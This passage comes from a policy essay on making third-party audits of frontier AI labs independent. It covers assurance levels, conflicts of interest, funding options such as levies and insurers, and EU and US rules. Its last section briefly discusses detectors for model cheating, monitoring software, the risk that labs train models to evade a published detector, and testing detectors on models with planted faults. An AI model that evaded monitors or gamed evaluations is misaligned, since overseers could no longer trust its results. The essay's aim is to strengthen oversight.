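| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts |
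| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of revenue, published terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the lab; an overseer can inspect the audit |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

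In January 2026 the best existing assessments reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies and did not think the top two levels were feasible yet. AAL-1 has the lightest independence rules, and its auditors take most of the lab's statements on trust. This keeps basic audits cheap enough to become common, but it could also make leniency hard to spot, because the auditor collects little evidence that others can check.

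As a compromise, they bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the lab they audit but let other team members own shares if they disclose them. Many experts received shares while working at the labs, so a total ban might leave too few auditors. Former employees also struggle to sell shares in a private company quickly. That excuse became weaker for former Anthropic staff when the company listed in November. Once any restrictions on selling expire, an audit team could reasonably ask all its members to sell.

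Cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and paid providers, in either direction, would weaken the ties between the two. If a long wait ruled out too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent lab employee work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They admit that the subcontractor could then do the real work while the lead auditor led in name only. As a partial remedy, they would have lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial auditing.

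Standard contracts would do more to protect auditors' access and freedom to publish, because a lab could no longer choose the assessor that accepts the softest terms. Under the proposal, an arbitrator or a standards body, rather than the lab, would settle disputes over redactions, such as a disagreement between METR and Anthropic about whether a passage fell into a protected category. If a lab refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. These terms cost little money, but the labs would have to give up powers they now have, so they may not agree without pressure from customers or governments.

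GovAI also discusses rotating assessors, to reduce familiarity and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. If each assessor also had a fixed term that the lab could neither end early nor renew, a harsh report would not reduce the assessor's expected fees from that lab. In the earlier renewal example, such a report cost the assessor $4 million in expected fees. But each new team would spend its first months learning how the lab works, and a lab with a complicated training system might prefer assessors who don't yet understand it.

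Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit overseer modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and revoke bad auditors' accreditation, and it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To limit capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would have a say in appointments.

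The overseer would need to repeat only a minority of audits. By the earlier calculation, an assessor with five equal lab clients is better off being honest once the chance of exposure passes about 9%. If a repeat audit catches softened findings half the time, the overseer would need to repeat about 18% of audits. At $1 million each, repeating one in five would add about $200,000 to the average cost of an audit. But the overseer would need legal power to make labs give the second auditor access.

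### Who should pay?

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work. They wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026. The lack of a recommended model matters for their own proposal, since AAL-3 requires payment from someone other than the lab.

| Payer | What it loosens | What remains | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
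| The lab | Nothing by itself | The lab can drop a strict assessor | Simple, and already possible |
| An insurer | The revenue tie | The insurer cares about its own losses and may keep the report private | Insurers have to be willing to cover AI risks |
| A public pool | The revenue tie, and the access tie if the law requires entry | The government's own interests | Taxes or fees, and slow legislation |
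| An industry levy | Revenue ties to any one lab | The labs' collective influence, if they run the fund | A small share of revenue |

Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and its policy pays at most $100 million. A $2 million audit that halved the chance would reduce expected harm by $50 million but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Governments could require more cover, though some insurers have asked for permission to exclude AI risks entirely.

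An insurer could also have staff ties to the assessors. Rajiv Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Bak-Coleman, he also sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. None of this is improper, but it shows that changing who pays for assessments doesn't by itself remove those ties.

A public pool of money for assessors would most closely resemble the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat's pollution trial. A government can also require a company to let inspectors in. But governments want their countries' AI companies to succeed, and an election can change what they consider a risk. A publicly funded assessor might also find it harder to criticise a minister's AI strategy than to criticise a lab.

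Who distributes the money from a levy matters a great deal. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. This fund could start quickly, but assessors would depend on the labs' own industry body for grants. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it and selecting qualified assessors as separate problems. Labs could pay into the fund without helping to allocate the money or select the assessors.

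The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit assessors, fund them and protect their independence. It criticises the current system, in which safety claims rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they have selected. With a clearinghouse, labs would no longer choose their assessors, but assessors would depend on one organisation for both their accreditation and their income, so they would need a way to appeal against its decisions.

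A levy could be very small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A levy of 0.1% would have raised $17 million in that quarter, enough for 17 audits at $1 million each. The levy would have increased the company's operating loss of $567 million by 3%.

At that rate, the levy would raise $68 million a year from Anthropic alone. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest assessors, has £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Private assessors are much smaller. In January, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. If a 50-person assessor cost $400,000 per employee, including computing, its budget would be $20 million, and the levy on Anthropic could support three assessors of that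 size. Governments could therefore fix a shortage of money fairly easily. A shortage of qualified people would take longer to fix, and a lab that had paid the levy could still refuse to let an assessor in.

### What Europe and the White House ask for

The EU has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to be obeying the EU's AI Act. Signatories must get independent external evaluations of their models if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote about the code in January.

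The code evidently left open what "independent" requires. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what independence and qualifications external evaluators should have, for a workshop planned for July. The Commission's AI Office has since presented a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict definition could backfire because of the exception for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator. If the rules disqualified every evaluator that had accepted computing credits from a lab, for instance, a signatory might truthfully report that none was available and go without external evaluation.

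The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would give the Commission access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and everything the developer's employees can see. This would improve access more than any other measure discussed here, because the developer couldn't refuse. It wouldn't help private assessors that labs hire under the code.

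The American timetable is faster and vaguer. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. The deadline comes from the voluntary White House Accord, which seems to have no public definition of independence. Under the reported terms, a company could hire a firm that already earned large consulting fees from it, as Enron's auditor did.

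The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about a US executive order on frontier AI, arguing that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". The six companies could answer part of this complaint without waiting for new rules. Each could publish its auditor's name, fee and other business with the company, and say who can dismiss the auditor.

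### Too few people and too many secrets

The best objection to strict rules is that too few people in such a small field could meet them. Suppose 300 people are qualified to examine a frontier model and 100 of them have worked at a lab in the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period that covered every lab would exclude a third of the workforce, including many who know best how labs train their models. A rule that covered only a person's former employer would exclude far fewer people from each audit, because someone who had left Google could still audit OpenAI. It would also prevent the most obvious conflict, which is auditing a former employer, though former Google employees may still own shares in Google, which competes with OpenAI.

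Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors. Universities have many people with the right technical skills, and most of them have never worked for an AI lab. But some would like to, so a graduate student who audits a lab may apply for a job there a few months later.

Labs also have good reason to keep secrets, since a stolen model or a leaked training method could help criminals or foreign governments as well as competitors. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", in a secure form suited to the purpose. Other industries have found ways to show secrets to outsiders. During a merger, companies often give confidential records to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. Labs can similarly require assessors to work on site and on company devices.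 Software can also let assessors test a model without seeing it, or without the lab seeing the tests. This has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems.

Secrecy is a good reason to limit how many people see a model and what information they can take away. It is a much weaker reason to let the lab choose the assessor or make the final decision on redactions, since an overseer with the right security clearance could do both. Secrecy is also a reason not to hire many assessors, because each additional team could leak secrets, and an assessor that works for several labs could carry secrets between them. A lab's secrets are safer with one trusted assessor, but then nobody is in a position to notice if that assessor becomes too friendly with the lab.

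### Should assessors build their own tools?

Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing a company and selling it other services. These boundaries could do damage if applied too broadly, because there are few good tools for studying AI models, and the people who test the models build many of them. An assessor that finds a new kind of cheating can write software to detect it the same week. If it had to wait for a separate company to see a market for that software, the next model might be released first. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, which is probably one of the main reasons to invite it.

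An assessor can use its own tool to inspect someone else's work without reviewing its own work. If Apollo sold its Watcher software to one lab, it shouldn't certify that lab's monitoring, but it could assess another lab's monitoring if it disclosed that it sold a rival product. If Apollo were banned from assessing its own customers' monitoring, it would have to choose at each lab between selling Watcher and doing the assessment, but it wouldn't have to give up the product entirely, as it would under a ban on tool-making.

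Assessors also need to let others test their tools. If only the assessor can run its detector, others can't easily check a report that the detector found nothing, even if the assessor is independent. Publishing the detector would let labs train their models to evade it. A second assessor could instead test it privately on models with planted faults and publish the share of faults the detector caught. For a $1 million audit, a $50,000 test would add 5% to the price.
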